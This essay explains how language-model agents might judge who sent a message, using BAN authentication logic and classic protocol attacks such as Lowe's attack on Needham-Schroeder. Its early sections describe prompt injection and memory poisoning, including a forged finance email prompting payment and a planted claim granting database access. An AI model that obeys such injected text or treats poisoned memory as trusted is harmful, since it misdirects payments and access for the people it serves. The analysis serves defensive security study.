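# Can Language Model Agents Reason Soundly About Who Sent a Message?

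## What does an agent have to go on when a message arrives?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to software that can send mail, run programs or make payments based on its output. Companies now give agents a lot of work that consists of reading messages and acting on them, and whether an agent should act often depends on who sent the message.

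Suppose a company has an agent that pays any invoice the finance department approves. An email reaches the accounts inbox: "This is Dana from finance. Pay invoice 4471 today, £1,000." The company does employ a Dana in finance, and a human clerk could phone her to check. To judge whether she sent the email, the agent has only the text it is given and any checks that someone has built into the software around it.

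### From the inbox to the transcript

The model reads its mail through a layer of ordinary software called the scaffold. The model writes a request to use the mail tool, and the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this to developers as a loop in which each new request contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's results. The transcript is all the text the model reads at a given moment, from every source.

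*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the transcript as one continuous stream of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The stream contains system instructions, user messages, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning. The scaffold puts a role tag around each piece to mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself (the "assistant"). OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the layout used by its gpt-oss models, adds a role for the application's developer. The layout reserves special tokens for its markers, so a scaffold that encodes all outside text as ordinary tokens can stop a stranger from creating a marker by typing its characters.

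The tags are meant to indicate how the model should treat the text inside them. According to Ye and colleagues, a user tag means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. An assistant tag means that the model wrote the text and can continue from it, and a tool tag means that the text is outside content the model should take in but never obey. The roles are also ranked in case they conflict. In the gpt-oss layout, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

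How much a tag reveals about origin depends on who can get words inside it.

| Part of the transcript | Usual role tag | Who can put words there |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | system or developer | The model's provider and the application's developer |
| The user's request | user | The person at the keyboard, and anyone whose text that person pastes in |
| An email or web page | tool or user | Anyone who can write to the inbox or edit the page |
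| Other tool results | tool or user | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data |
| Stored memory | varies with the scaffold | The agent, and through it the authors of anything it has read |
| The model's earlier output | assistant | The model and the application's developer |

The user tag is the loosest of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, defines the user role as input from end users and a catch-all for other data. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inserts several items before the person's first request. One item with a user tag describes the working directory and the command shell, and nobody typed it. Another item with a user tag collects instructions from several places. An item with a developer tag can come from a configuration file on the user's own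 machine.

Tool results can also appear under the user tag. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the Claude interface has no separate tool role, so results are placed in labelled blocks inside user messages. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for describing what goes into a transcript, likewise lists observations and tool results under "user". The email about invoice 4471 could therefore appear under a tool tag in one company's system and a user tag in another's, even if the same person sent it. The user tag also does not guarantee that there is a user. OpenAI notes that when a developer builds on its interface, the model cannot know whether any end user exists apart from the developer.

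The assistant tag is meant to mark the model's own words, but developers can submit assistant messages that the model never produced, as OpenAI also points out. Summaries make it even harder to tell where text came from. Models can read only a limited amount at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, Bolin writes, the model summarised the conversation and its summary became the new input. A summary like that restates an email in the model's own phrasing, and later turns may not show that the content came from an email.

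Memory also carries text from one session to the next. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent now saves memories automatically, where users once had to ask for it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, the scaffold combines retrieved memories with the user's request before the model starts to reason. The attacker only adds text to one tool result, once. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory directly, change the system instructions or speak through the user's channel. For the attack to work, the agent must save something during ordinary work, the attacker must control what it saves, and a later session must retrieve it. The agent then treats the entry as trusted prior knowledge. In the payments example, the agent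 might read the email in March and save a note that Dana approves invoices by email. In June, that note could appear beside a genuine request with nothing to show that it was based only on a stranger's email.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a model will read it so that the model gives the text authority its author does not have. The text may be a chat message disguised as system instructions or a web page containing a fake user command.

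The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the weakness to how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares it with an older attack in which a database runs input as a command. Programmers can fix the older problem because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between the two, so the agency thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. Role tags mark the distinction in the transcript, but how closely models follow it has to be tested by experiment.

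### Claimed, role-based and authenticated provenance

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean by a message's provenance, or origin.

Claimed provenance is what the writer states or implies in the text about where the message comes from. In the example, it includes the sentence "This is Dana from finance", the invoice number, which suggests an insider, and the brisk tone of someone with a payment run to finish. A stranger could supply all of these. The email is cleartext, meaning that it has no cryptographic protection and that anyone with access to the channel can write or alter it.

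Role-based provenance is the origin suggested by a message's place and tag in the transcript. The scaffold fetched the email with the mail tool and tagged it accordingly. If the scaffold works properly, the tag correctly shows that the text came from the inbox, but it doesn't identify the sender, because anyone can send mail to the inbox. *PIPES* (2026), a defence that checks tool responses by their source, requires its checker to attribute a piece of text to the most specific producer that the available markers identify, not to the container it arrived in, such as an inbox or a web page. The checker must also determine the source before it looks at the content, so that claims in the content cannot change the answer.

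Authenticated provenance is origin established by a check outside the text. The email about invoice 4471 has none. It would have some if Dana's mail program attached a code that only she could produce and the scaffold verified the code before the model read anything. Kawada and Kellis give a similar case, in which a code is computed over a tool's output and checked outside the transcript. A line in the body of the email reading "signature verified" would only be claimed provenance, because an outsider could write the same line.

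A role tag sometimes indicates that a message's sender passed a check. Suppose Dana types her request into the company's chat window, which opens only to people who have logged in. If the scaffold applies the user tag only to text from that window, the tag indicates a successful login. It is then as reliable as the login and the scaffold's tagging, and it would no longer indicate a login if someone changed the software to put search results under the same tag.

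### Who, when, with what authority, and whether it is true

Suppose the company does set up a check, and the email passes. The agent now has good reason to think the words came from Dana. Three other questions remain open, though it is easy to assume the check answers them too.

When the message was written also matters. "Today" in the email means the day Dana wrote it. If she wrote it in October and someone sends a copy in December, the agent should not pay, even though every word is hers.

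Dana's authority also matters. She may be allowed to approve payments only up to £500, or may have moved to marketing last week. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes the source of an input from what that source is allowed to do, and gives an example in which the agent is wrong only about the second. An agent reads in a malicious document that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and stores the claim. Alice herself later asks for access, and the agent lets her into databases she has no right to open.

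The agent also has to consider whether the message is true. Invoice 4471 might be for £100, the company might have paid it already, or a fraudulent supplier might have fooled Dana. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) draws on the standard distinction in work on digital signatures between a message that nobody could have forged and a message that is true, since someone can honestly sign a mistaken statement.

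Jurisdiction is a principal's authority to be believed on a given matter. A principal is any party that can send messages or hold authority, such as Dana, the mail server or the stranger. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in its guidance for Claude, for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.) If Dana has jurisdiction over what finance has approved, the agent can infer "finance approves invoice 4471" from "Dana says that finance approves invoice 4471". She may not have jurisdiction over whether the goods arrived.

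In the *Model Spec*, a message's role tag specifies both its source and how much authority its instructions have. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, but a higher-ranking instruction can delegate some to them. The payments company did this by telling its agent to pay what finance approves, so whether the agent should pay the £1,000 depends on whether the email's sender is in finance. Without that instruction, the agent could treat the email as information and not pay.

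### What cryptography can contribute

The checks that establish origin outside the text mostly use keys, which are long numbers that software uses in calculations on messages. With a shared key, Dana's mail program and the scaffold hold the same secret number. Dana's program can use it to compute a message authentication code, a short string that depends on both the key and the exact words of the email. The scaffold repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, someone who holds the key produced the code for those words. If the email had been changed in transit, say from £1,000 to £9,000, the results would differ. Because the scaffold also holds the key, it could have made the code itself. The scaffold can rule that out, but an outside auditor could not do so from the code alone.

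A key pair removes that limitation. Dana keeps a private key to herself and publishes a matching public key. Her mail program uses the private key to sign the email, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature without being able to make one. Both the scaffold and the auditor can now check it.

Neither method shows when Dana sent the message. In a replay, an attacker who has copied a signed email sends it again, and the signature verifies because it is genuine. A message is fresh if it was sent recently and not copied from an earlier exchange. The scaffold can ensure freshness with a nonce, a number used only once. It picks a random number and sends it to Dana, who includes it in her signed reply. She could not have signed that number before the scaffold chose it, so the reply must be new.

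All of this depends on beliefs that the check does not establish. When the scaffold verifies a signature with "Dana's public key", it relies on the belief that the key is hers. If an impostor has registered a different key under her name, the impostor's signatures will verify too. A belief of this kind about a key, a channel or a party is a trust anchor. Another trust anchor is the belief that only Dana has her private key.

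### Sound, as opposed to usually right

In logic an argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. (Logicians also call a set of rules sound, if the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood.) An agent that has checked a signature could argue as follows:

1. The signature on this message verifies under a certain public key.
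2. Only Dana can make signatures that verify under that key.
3. So Dana signed this message.

An agent with nothing but the email could argue in the same form:

1. This message contains the words "This is Dana from finance".
2. Only Dana writes those words.
3. So Dana wrote this message.

Both arguments are valid, but the second has a false premise, since anyone can write those words. It is therefore unsound even when the agent correctly concludes that Dana wrote the email.

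A company cares whether its agent is right, and a record of past messages can help with that only while new messages come from the same mix of senders. If 990 of the last 1,000 such emails came from Dana, an agent that believed them all would have been right 99% of the time. Few clerks do better, though at £1,000 each the ten errors would have cost £10,000. The agent could reasonably argue that nearly all messages like this come from Dana, so this one probably does. That argument fails once somebody discovers that the agent pays on those words, because an impostor can then send as many such emails as they like, and the 99% describes only the people who had written before.

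A valid signature does not make the sender's identity certain either, because a forger always has some chance of guessing the right number. With a well-designed scheme that chance is negligible, and the forger cannot raise it by writing a more convincing email.

Sound reasoning requires true premises but not grounds for believing them, so an agent can reason soundly by luck. An agent that assumes without any grounds that a key is Dana's reasons soundly if the key happens to be hers, even though it would have reasoned the same way about an impostor's key.

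## How does a formal logic work out who said something?

Programs had to establish who sent a message long before language models existed. Two programs can do this over a network by running an authentication protocol, a fixed exchange of messages after which each should be entitled to believe that it is dealing with the other and not with an intruder. Most of these protocols have only a few messages, yet their designers have often got them wrong. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) sets out a small logic for finding the mistakes, known as BAN logic after the three surnames. The logic derives what a recipient may conclude about where a message came from, given the message and what the recipient already believes.

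In a longer report under the same title, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) also explain the main idea in everyday words. If you believe that only you and Joe know a key, you should believe that anything you receive encrypted with that key came originally from Joe.

Protocol designers still use the logic. *Can Cross-Layer Design Bridge Security and Efficiency?* (2026) proposes an authentication scheme for exchanging healthcare information and uses a BAN proof to check, among other goals, that one party can be sure it shares a key with another.

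### The vocabulary

The letters P and Q stand for principals, X for a statement and K for a key.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P believes X | P is entitled to believe X and may act as though it is true |
| P sees X | Someone has sent P a message containing X, and P can read and repeat X |
| P said X | P once sent a message containing X, perhaps long ago, and believed X at the time |
| P controls X | P has jurisdiction over X, so others should trust P about it |
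| fresh(X) | Nobody sent X in any message before the current run of the protocol |
| P ←K→ Q | K is a good shared key, which nobody except P, Q and principals they trust will ever discover |
| K ↦ P | K is P's public key, and nobody except P and principals P trusts will ever discover the matching private key, K⁻¹ |
| {X}K | X encrypted under the key K |

"Believes" is a technical term here. A principal, such as a mail server, believes X if it has adequate grounds for acting on X, whether or not it has a mind. The definition of "sees" requires only that "someone" sent the statement, so a principal can see a statement without believing anything about who sent it.

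Encryption scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Burrows and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter an encrypted section or piece one together from smaller sections, and that a recipient can tell whether it has decrypted with the right key. Encryption under a shared key therefore serves the same purpose as the message authentication code on Dana's email, and encryption under a private key, written {X}K⁻¹, serves as a signature.

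### Three rules

In each rule, the premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it. The message-meaning rule takes a recipient from an encrypted message to its origin:

```
P believes (P ←K→ Q)        P sees {X}K
---------------------------------------
P believes (Q said X)
```

If P believes that it shares the key K only with Q, and P receives X encrypted under K, P may believe that Q once said X. For signatures, P may draw the same conclusion if it believes that K is Q's public key (K ↦ Q) and sees X signed with the matching private key ({X}K⁻¹). A third version covers shared secrets such as passwords, and it requires the message to contain the secret instead of being encrypted under a key.

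The conclusion is in the past tense, because Q may have said X years ago. The nonce-verification rule brings it into the present:

```
P believes fresh(X)        P believes (Q said X)
------------------------------------------------
P believes (Q believes X)
```

If P believes that X is recent and that Q said it, P may conclude that Q believes X now. The logic divides time into two periods, past and present, and the present begins at the start of the current run. For simplicity, Burrows and colleagues also require for this rule that X contain no encrypted part.

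The jurisdiction rule then takes P from what Q believes to what P itself may believe:

```
P believes (Q controls X)        P believes (Q believes X)
----------------------------------------------------------
P believes X
```

When an analyst can't derive the belief a protocol is meant to produce, the protocol often has a fault. Burrows and colleagues give the example of an early login exchange for the Andrew file system, in which a server B sends a client A a new key in the last message. A can derive that B once said the key was good, but not that B now believes it, because nothing in that message is fresh to A. An intruder could therefore replay the last message of an old exchange and get A to use an old key, which the intruder might have discovered since. Adding a nonce that A chose earlier in the exchange fixes the problem.

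### Turning messages into formulas

The logic's rules apply to formulas, but real messages are strings of bits, so before analysing a protocol somebody has to rewrite each message as a formula that states what it means. This step is called idealization.

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed, shows what this involves. A client A wants to talk to a service B. A server S already shares one key with A, called Kas, and another with B, called Kbs. A sends S a request in cleartext, and S answers with Message 2:

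```
Real message:   S → A:  {Ts, L, Kab, B, {Ts, L, Kab, A}Kbs}Kas
Idealized:      S → A:  {Ts, (A ←Kab→ B), {Ts, (A ←Kab→ B)}Kbs}Kas
```

Ts is the time when S made the message, L is how long the message stays valid, and Kab is a new key for A and B to use with each other. The inner section is a ticket that A will pass on to B, and only B can read it. The idealized message replaces Kab, which is just a number in the real message, with the statement that Kab is a good key for A and B, and it merges L into the timestamp.

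The bits of Message 2 don't determine that reading. Burrows and colleagues offer a rough guideline that a message may be read as X if its recipient can deduce that the sender must have believed X when sending it. Applying the guideline requires understanding the whole protocol. In *Knowledge and Security*, a survey of how researchers use logics of knowledge in security, Pucella (2013) calls idealization "somewhat subjective". A proof in the logic therefore applies to someone's interpretation of the messages.

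The idealized protocol omits A's opening request, which consists of the names A and B in cleartext. Burrows and colleagues leave out all cleartext "simply because it can be forged", and they write in the longer report that it "provides no guarantees of any kind". They regard cleartext mostly as a source of hints about what to put in the encrypted messages. Kerberos can tolerate a forged request because S replies with a message that only A can read, whoever sent the names, so S needs no belief about who asked.

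### Deriving one belief

Message 2 is supposed to leave A believing that Kab is a good key for talking to B. The derivation below follows Burrows and colleagues, except that it includes line 7, which they leave implicit. In it, "ticket" stands for the ticket for B.

| Line | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A believes (A ←Kas→ S) | Assumption |
| 2 | A believes fresh(Ts) | Assumption |
| 3 | A believes (S controls (A ←K→ B)), for any key K | Assumption |
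| 4 | A sees {Ts, (A ←Kab→ B), ticket}Kas | Message 2 arrives |
| 5 | A believes (S said (Ts, (A ←Kab→ B), ticket)) | Inferred from 1 and 4 by message-meaning |
| 6 | A believes (S said (Ts, (A ←Kab→ B))) | Inferred from 5, since whoever said the whole said its parts |
| 7 | A believes fresh(Ts, (A ←Kab→ B)) | Inferred from 2, since a message with a fresh part is fresh |
| 8 | A believes (S believes (Ts, (A ←Kab→ B))) | Inferred from 6 and 7 by nonce-verification |
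| 9 | A believes (S believes (A ←Kab→ B)) | Inferred from 8, since whoever believes the whole believes its parts |
| 10 | A believes (S controls (A ←Kab→ B)) | Inferred from 3, with Kab in place of K |
| 11 | A believes (A ←Kab→ B) | Inferred from 9 and 10 by jurisdiction |

Line 6 drops the ticket because it is encrypted, and nonce-verification applies only to statements with no encrypted part.

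Lines 1 to 3 are A's trust anchors. If an intruder has stolen Kas, line 1 is false, and A will still reach line 11 from a message the intruder wrote. Line 2 depends on A's clock agreeing with the server's, because A did not choose Ts and cannot otherwise judge it recent. Burrows and colleagues note that systems can approximate this agreement by keeping clocks within a few minutes of each other and detecting replays inside that interval, but that some Kerberos implementations do not check for replays.

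The derivation also shows that after Message 2, A believes it has a good key for talking to B but has no evidence that B is running. A then sends B the ticket, with a timestamp encrypted under Kab. A can derive that B also believes the key is good only when B answers in the optional fourth message.

### What the logic makes of Dana's email

Let G be the company's agent and let X be the statement "finance approves payment of £1,000 on invoice 4471". When the cleartext email arrives, the logic yields one line:

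G sees X.

G can derive nothing more about the sender, because every version of the message-meaning rule needs a key or a secret that G already associates with Dana, and the email has neither. The words "This is Dana from finance" are just more text that G sees. The sender line doesn't help either, since anyone can forge one, as Pucella notes in passing. The derivation never reaches "Dana said X", so the freshness and jurisdiction rules can't be applied.

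Dana may still have written the email, and the logic gives G no grounds for believing that a stranger did. G can use the email as a hint, for example by asking Dana about the invoice in the chat window, where she has to log in.

Encrypting the email under the agent's own public key would keep it private but would not show who sent it. In one protocol that Burrows and colleagues analyse, A starts by sending B a number encrypted under B's public key. Only B can read the number, but anyone could have sent it, because everyone has B's public key. B can therefore derive only that it sees the number.

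Suppose instead that Dana signs X together with a nonce N from the scaffold. If G believes the matching public key is Dana's, the message-meaning rule gives "G believes (Dana said (X, N))". G knows N is new, so the nonce-verification rule gives "G believes (Dana believes X)". If G also believes that Dana has jurisdiction over what finance approves, G may believe X.

Somebody still has to decide that "Pay invoice 4471 today, £1,000" means X. Protocol designers idealize each message once, in advance, and their messages have a fixed format. In an agent that reads email, the language model has to do this for every new message. Dana's signature covers her words but not the model's interpretation of them.

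In practice, Dana's mail program would sign a hash of the email, a short string computed from its full text. Burrows and colleagues add a rule for this. If P believes that Q said the hash of X, and P sees X itself, P may believe that Q said X. They compare signing a hash to a manager signing a document that a subordinate prepared. The manager may not have read the details, but she expects everyone to act as though she had. The rule also requires that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

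### A principal's own messages

If P and Q share a key, both can encrypt with it. An intruder could record a message that P sent and play it back to P. P would see X encrypted under the shared key, and the message-meaning rule as printed above would lead P to believe that Q had said X.

Burrows and colleagues prevent this with a side condition. They treat {X}K as shorthand for "{X}K from R", where R is whoever made the message, and the rule applies only if R is not P. They consider it realistic to assume that principals can recognise and ignore their own messages. In Kerberos, for example, A encrypts its name and a timestamp under Kab and sends them to B, and B replies with the timestamp plus one, encrypted under the same key. Either the name or the increment would be enough for A to tell B's reply from its own message.

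So at the payments company, a scaffold that shares a key with Dana's mail program must be able to tell its own codes from hers. An ordinary program can do that by keeping a record or by putting its name in everything it sends. A language model reading a transcript has a harder time, because neither an assistant tag nor a saved note reliably shows who wrote the words. For example, the agent might mistake its own old note about Dana's approvals for a statement of company policy written by someone else.

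### When are the rules true?

A derivation shows that a belief follows from the rules and assumptions. Whether the belief is true depends on whether the rules can be trusted, and researchers needed several attempts to say when they can.

In the 1989 report, Burrows and colleagues model a principal's beliefs as a set of formulas. Whenever the premises of a rule are in the set, its conclusion is too. The rules can't fail under this definition because they are built into it. They give a separate account of when beliefs are true and accept that some will be false. Every belief is guaranteed to be true only if all the initial ones are.

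*A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (Abadi and Tuttle, 1991) defines what a proof in such a logic establishes. It calls each possible history of a system a run. A principal believes a statement if it is true in every "good" run that the principal cannot tell apart from the actual one. Good runs are those in which the principal's initial assumptions hold. The definition needs this restriction because an intruder might guess a key by luck. A principal can never rule that out, so without the restriction no principal could believe that a key was good.

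They also changed the logic. In their version, a key is good if only its two owners encrypt with it, because the message-meaning rule depends on who uses the key. Keeping the key secret is one way to ensure that nobody else uses it. They also dropped the assumption that principals believe whatever they send, because some reasonable protocols require a principal to forward messages it has no opinion about, and because honesty is hard to define. Their jurisdiction rule requires only that an authority has recently said something. They then proved that their revised rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

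Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella (2017), in *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics*, translate BAN logic into more basic notions of knowledge, time and probability. Each principal has a record of events, which gains send(j, s) when the principal sends the string s to principal j, and recv(s) when it receives s. The receive event doesn't include a sender, because the receiver may not be able to tell who sent s. A principal knows that a statement is true if the statement holds in every situation where the principal would have the same record.

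In the payments example, the agent therefore cannot know who wrote the email. Dana sends it in one run, and a stranger sends the same characters in another. The agent's record contains recv(s) either way, so it does not know in either run that Dana was the sender. The stranger can always produce the characters because Halpern and colleagues assume that anyone can generate every principal's name and every unencrypted formula. But a principal can produce a string encrypted under a key only if it has the key or has received that string before.

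Knowledge in this sense is too demanding even for signed messages, since a forger might guess the key. Halpern and colleagues therefore define belief relative to good runs, as Abadi and Tuttle did, but with probabilities. A principal believes F if it meets two conditions:

- It does not rule out that the run is good. In at least one situation it considers possible, a good run has a probability above zero.
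- It knows, with probability 1, that F is true if the run is good.

The analyst chooses which runs count as good. Good runs typically exclude unfortunate events, such as an intruder guessing a nonce, and they should be very likely, so that principals have reasonable grounds for relying on them. But the definition also permits much worse choices. An analyst could count a run as good only if nobody except Dana ever writes "This is Dana from finance". The agent would then believe, in the formal sense, that Dana sent the email.

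Halpern and colleagues' treatment of probability shows what is wrong with that choice. They assign probabilities to chance events, such as which nonce a program picks, but not to an intruder's decisions, such as whom to attack. Instead, they consider each possible strategy separately. An intruder is unlikely to guess a long random number under any feasible strategy, but a stranger whose strategy is to write "This is Dana from finance" always succeeds in writing it.

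Using these definitions, Halpern and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the translated BAN rules are valid under certain conditions. All the rules require that principals start with only the keys and nonces they are supposed to have, plus a finite number of guesses. Principals must also be limited to Dolev-Yao abilities, which means they can split messages, join them, and encrypt or decrypt with keys they hold, but can't break the encryption.

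The message-meaning rule for shared keys further requires the recipient to be "non-forging", meaning that it always puts its own name on the messages it encrypts. If a message is encrypted with a key that only the agent and Dana's mail program hold, one of them must have made it. The agent always names itself, so if the name inside is not the agent's, the message came from Dana's program. This condition is the formal counterpart of the requirement that principals recognise their own messages. An agent that doesn't reliably label its own output cannot use the rule.

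Nonce-verification requires the sender to be honest. Halpern and colleagues define an honest sender as one that is non-forging and sends a statement only if it knows with probability 1 that the statement is true and will remain true for the short period that counts as recent. A sender who sincerely says something false would normally fail this test. The rule also requires that in a good run, principals never become certain that the run is bad.

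Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is a minimum test of the translation. A translation that turned every BAN formula into "true" would also pass. But making the definitions precise exposed a mistake in Abadi and Tuttle's definition of "said". When a principal forwards an encrypted message that it cannot open, whether it has "said" the contents depends on what it knew about the string at the time. Abadi and Tuttle's definition fails when one encrypted message is inside another, and under that definition the original message-meaning rule is not sound, contrary to their claim. Other researchers had already noticed the error.

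Few people could meet the strict honesty condition in everything they write. Abadi and Tuttle's version of jurisdiction requires less of Dana for approvals. If the company has decided that an invoice is approved whenever Dana says it is, her statement makes it true, and the agent only needs to establish that she made it recently.

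## Why did authentication protocols fail after being argued or proved correct?

A derivation in BAN logic depends on its premises and on how someone interprets the messages, and authentication protocols have failed because of mistakes in both. Clark and Jacob (1997), in *A Survey of Authentication Protocol Literature*, report that researchers often found flaws in protocols long after publication. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published an influential protocol based on shared keys in 1978. Denning and Sacco showed in 1981 that it was flawed and proposed protocols of their own, and in 1994 Abadi showed that one of those was flawed too. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on a second protocol from the 1978 paper, based on public keys, which Burrows, Abadi and Needham had already analysed with their logic.

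### The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assumed that an intruder could sit on every communication path and alter, copy, replay or invent messages. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server. If A and B already have each other's keys, three messages remain:

```
1.  A → B:  {Na, A}Kb
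2.  B → A:  {Na, Nb}Ka
3.  A → B:  {Nb}Kb
```

Na and Nb are nonces that A and B choose. Ka and Kb are their public keys, so only B can read messages 1 and 3, and only A can read message 2.

Anyone could have sent message 1, because Kb is public. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) restates the argument that messages 2 and 3 do show who sent them. Only B can decrypt message 1 and learn Na, so when Na comes back in message 2, A should be sure it is talking to B. Only A can decrypt message 2 and learn Nb, so when Nb comes back in message 3, B should be sure it is talking to A.

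Burrows and colleagues turned this argument into a derivation. They treated the nonces as shared secrets, like passwords, that A and B can use to prove their identities to each other. They idealized message 3 as the statement "Na is a secret between A and B", with Nb attached as proof of origin. B's side of the derivation then runs as follows:

| Line | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B believes (Nb is a secret between A and B) | Assumption |
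| 2 | B believes fresh(Nb) | Assumption |
| 3 | B sees (Na is a secret between A and B), with Nb attached | Message 3 arrives |
| 4 | B believes (A said (Na is a secret between A and B)) | Inferred from 1 and 3 by message-meaning |
| 5 | B believes (A believes (Na is a secret between A and B)) | Inferred from 2 and 4 by nonce-verification |

A reaches the matching belief about B and Nb from message 2. Burrows and colleagues say that A and B can then use the nonces to sign further messages. If B receives a statement X and Na encrypted together under Kb, B may deduce that A sent X.

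The analysis did expose one weakness. A and B have to assume the server's messages containing the public keys are recent, so an intruder could replay an old message containing a key that has since been compromised. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding timestamps. They reported no fault in the three core messages.

### Lowe's attack

Lowe's intruder, I, is an ordinary network user with its own key pair. It can't break the encryption or guess a nonce, but it can intercept messages and forward encrypted ones that it can't read. The attack starts when A opens a session with I. At the same time, I runs a session with B, posing as A.

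| Step | Session | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with I | A → I: {Na, A}Ki | A opens an ordinary session. I decrypts the message and learns Na. |
| 2 | I, posing as A, with B | I → B: {Na, A}Kb | I encrypts the same contents for B. |
| 3 | I, posing as A, with B | B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka | B replies to A. I intercepts the reply but can't read it. |
| 4 | A with I | I → A: {Na, Nb}Ka | I forwards B's reply unchanged as its own. A finds Na in it, as expected. |
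| 5 | A with I | A → I: {Nb}Ki | A returns Nb in a message that I can read. |
| 6 | I, posing as A, with B | I → B: {Nb}Kb | I returns Nb to B, who concludes that A is there. |

A has unknowingly decrypted B's nonce for the intruder, who now knows both nonces and can keep writing to B as A. In Lowe's example, B is a bank, and the intruder orders it to transfer £1000 from A's account to his own.

Line 1 of B's derivation is false here because A gave Nb to I in step 5. A did so because it was also relying on a false premise, that only A and I knew Na. B had received Na from I in step 2, so when Na came back in step 4, A attributed B's message to I. The rules of the logic worked as intended, but both honest parties started from a false premise and so reached a false belief about who was speaking.

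Both premises rested on the assumption that the intruder was not a legitimate participant. Needham and Schroeder wrote that they were providing authentication to "principals that choose to communicate securely". Burrows and colleagues also stated that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy principals. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham "was jolly annoyed" by the attack. Paulson agrees with him that the protocol is correct by its own design criteria, but adds that almost nobody seems to have noticed what those criteria were.

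This defence is fair to the designers, but the assumption is stronger than it looks. A and B both want to communicate securely, and both follow the protocol exactly. I deceives B because A is also talking to somebody dishonest, and B cannot find out whom else A talks to. So B can rely on the protocol only if everyone with a registered key is trustworthy, or at least everyone A might contact.

Lowe's fix is to put the responder's name in message 2:

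```
2.  B → A:  {B, Na, Nb}Ka
```

In step 4, A would now expect I's name, find B's, and stop. The intruder I can't change the name because it can't read or alter the encrypted message. Lowe conjectured that the revised protocol would resist every attack that did not exploit the encryption method, and was still working on a proof.

### Weaknesses that the logic exposed

In other protocols, Burrows and colleagues found faults because they could not complete a derivation. The Andrew handshake is the login exchange whose last message an intruder could replay. It has four messages, all using a key Kab that A and B already share:

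```
1.  A → B:  A, {Na}Kab
2.  B → A:  {Na + 1, Nb}Kab
3.  A → B:  {Nb + 1}Kab
4.  B → A:  {K'ab, N'b}Kab
```

By the end of message 3, each side has good evidence that the other is present. That evidence does not cover message 4, which delivers the new key K'ab and a starting number, N'b, for later messages. A therefore has no good reason to believe that B is vouching for this key now, and an intruder who knows an old key can exploit that belief to impersonate B. A later version of the Andrew system adopted the remedy, which is to repeat Na in message 4.

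The shared-key protocol that Denning and Sacco criticised has a similar gap. To complete its derivation, Burrows, Abadi and Needham had to assume that B believes the new key is fresh, although nothing B receives supports that belief. They remark that the protocol's designers, who included Needham himself, had not realised they were making this assumption.

They also found two weaknesses in a draft of X.509, a standard from the international telecommunications committee CCITT. In its three-message version, A sends B a signed message containing a timestamp, a nonce, some open data and some private data encrypted under B's key. B replies with a similar message that includes a new nonce, Nb. A then signs Nb and sends it back.

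One weakness is that A signs the private data after encrypting it, and anyone can sign encrypted text without being able to read it. A third party could intercept somebody else's message, replace the signature with their own and pass off the private part as theirs. B is therefore not justified in believing that the signer knows what the private part contains. Signing the data before encrypting it solves the problem.

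The other weakness arises because the draft told B that it need not check the timestamp in the three-message version. The standard's authors seem to have hoped that A's signature on Nb would show that the first message was recent too. Burrows and colleagues describe how an intruder C could exploit this:

1. C sends B an old first message from A.
2. B replies with Nb, thinking that it is answering A.
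3. C gets A to open a session with C, and gives A the number Nb as though C had chosen it.
4. A signs Nb and sends it to C, as the protocol requires.
5. C passes the signed nonce to B, who takes it as proof that A's old message is new.

Their suggested remedy was to include B's name in the last message.

Like Lowe's intruder, C has its own keys, and A willingly opens a session with it. Adding a name fixes both protocols. So Burrows and colleagues had described a dishonest participant years before Lowe did, but still missed the attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol. This is probably because the X.509 derivation stopped for lack of a fresh message, which pointed to the fault, while the Needham-Schroeder derivation reached its goal, so they had no reason to look further.

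### A simplification that broke Otway-Rees

In the Otway-Rees protocol, A and B each share a key with a server S, which gives them a new key, Kab, to use with each other. M is an extra nonce.

```
1.  A → B:  M, A, B, {Na, M, A, B}Kas
2.  B → S:  M, A, B, {Na, M, A, B}Kas, {Nb, M, A, B}Kbs
3.  S → B:  M, {Na, Kab}Kas, {Nb, Kab}Kbs
4.  B → A:  M, {Na, Kab}Kas
```

After proving that the protocol reached its goals, Burrows and colleagues remarked in passing that Nb "need not be encrypted in the second message". In their logic, Nb shows that the server's reply is fresh. B knows that Nb is new whether or not others can read it, so encrypting it seems unnecessary.

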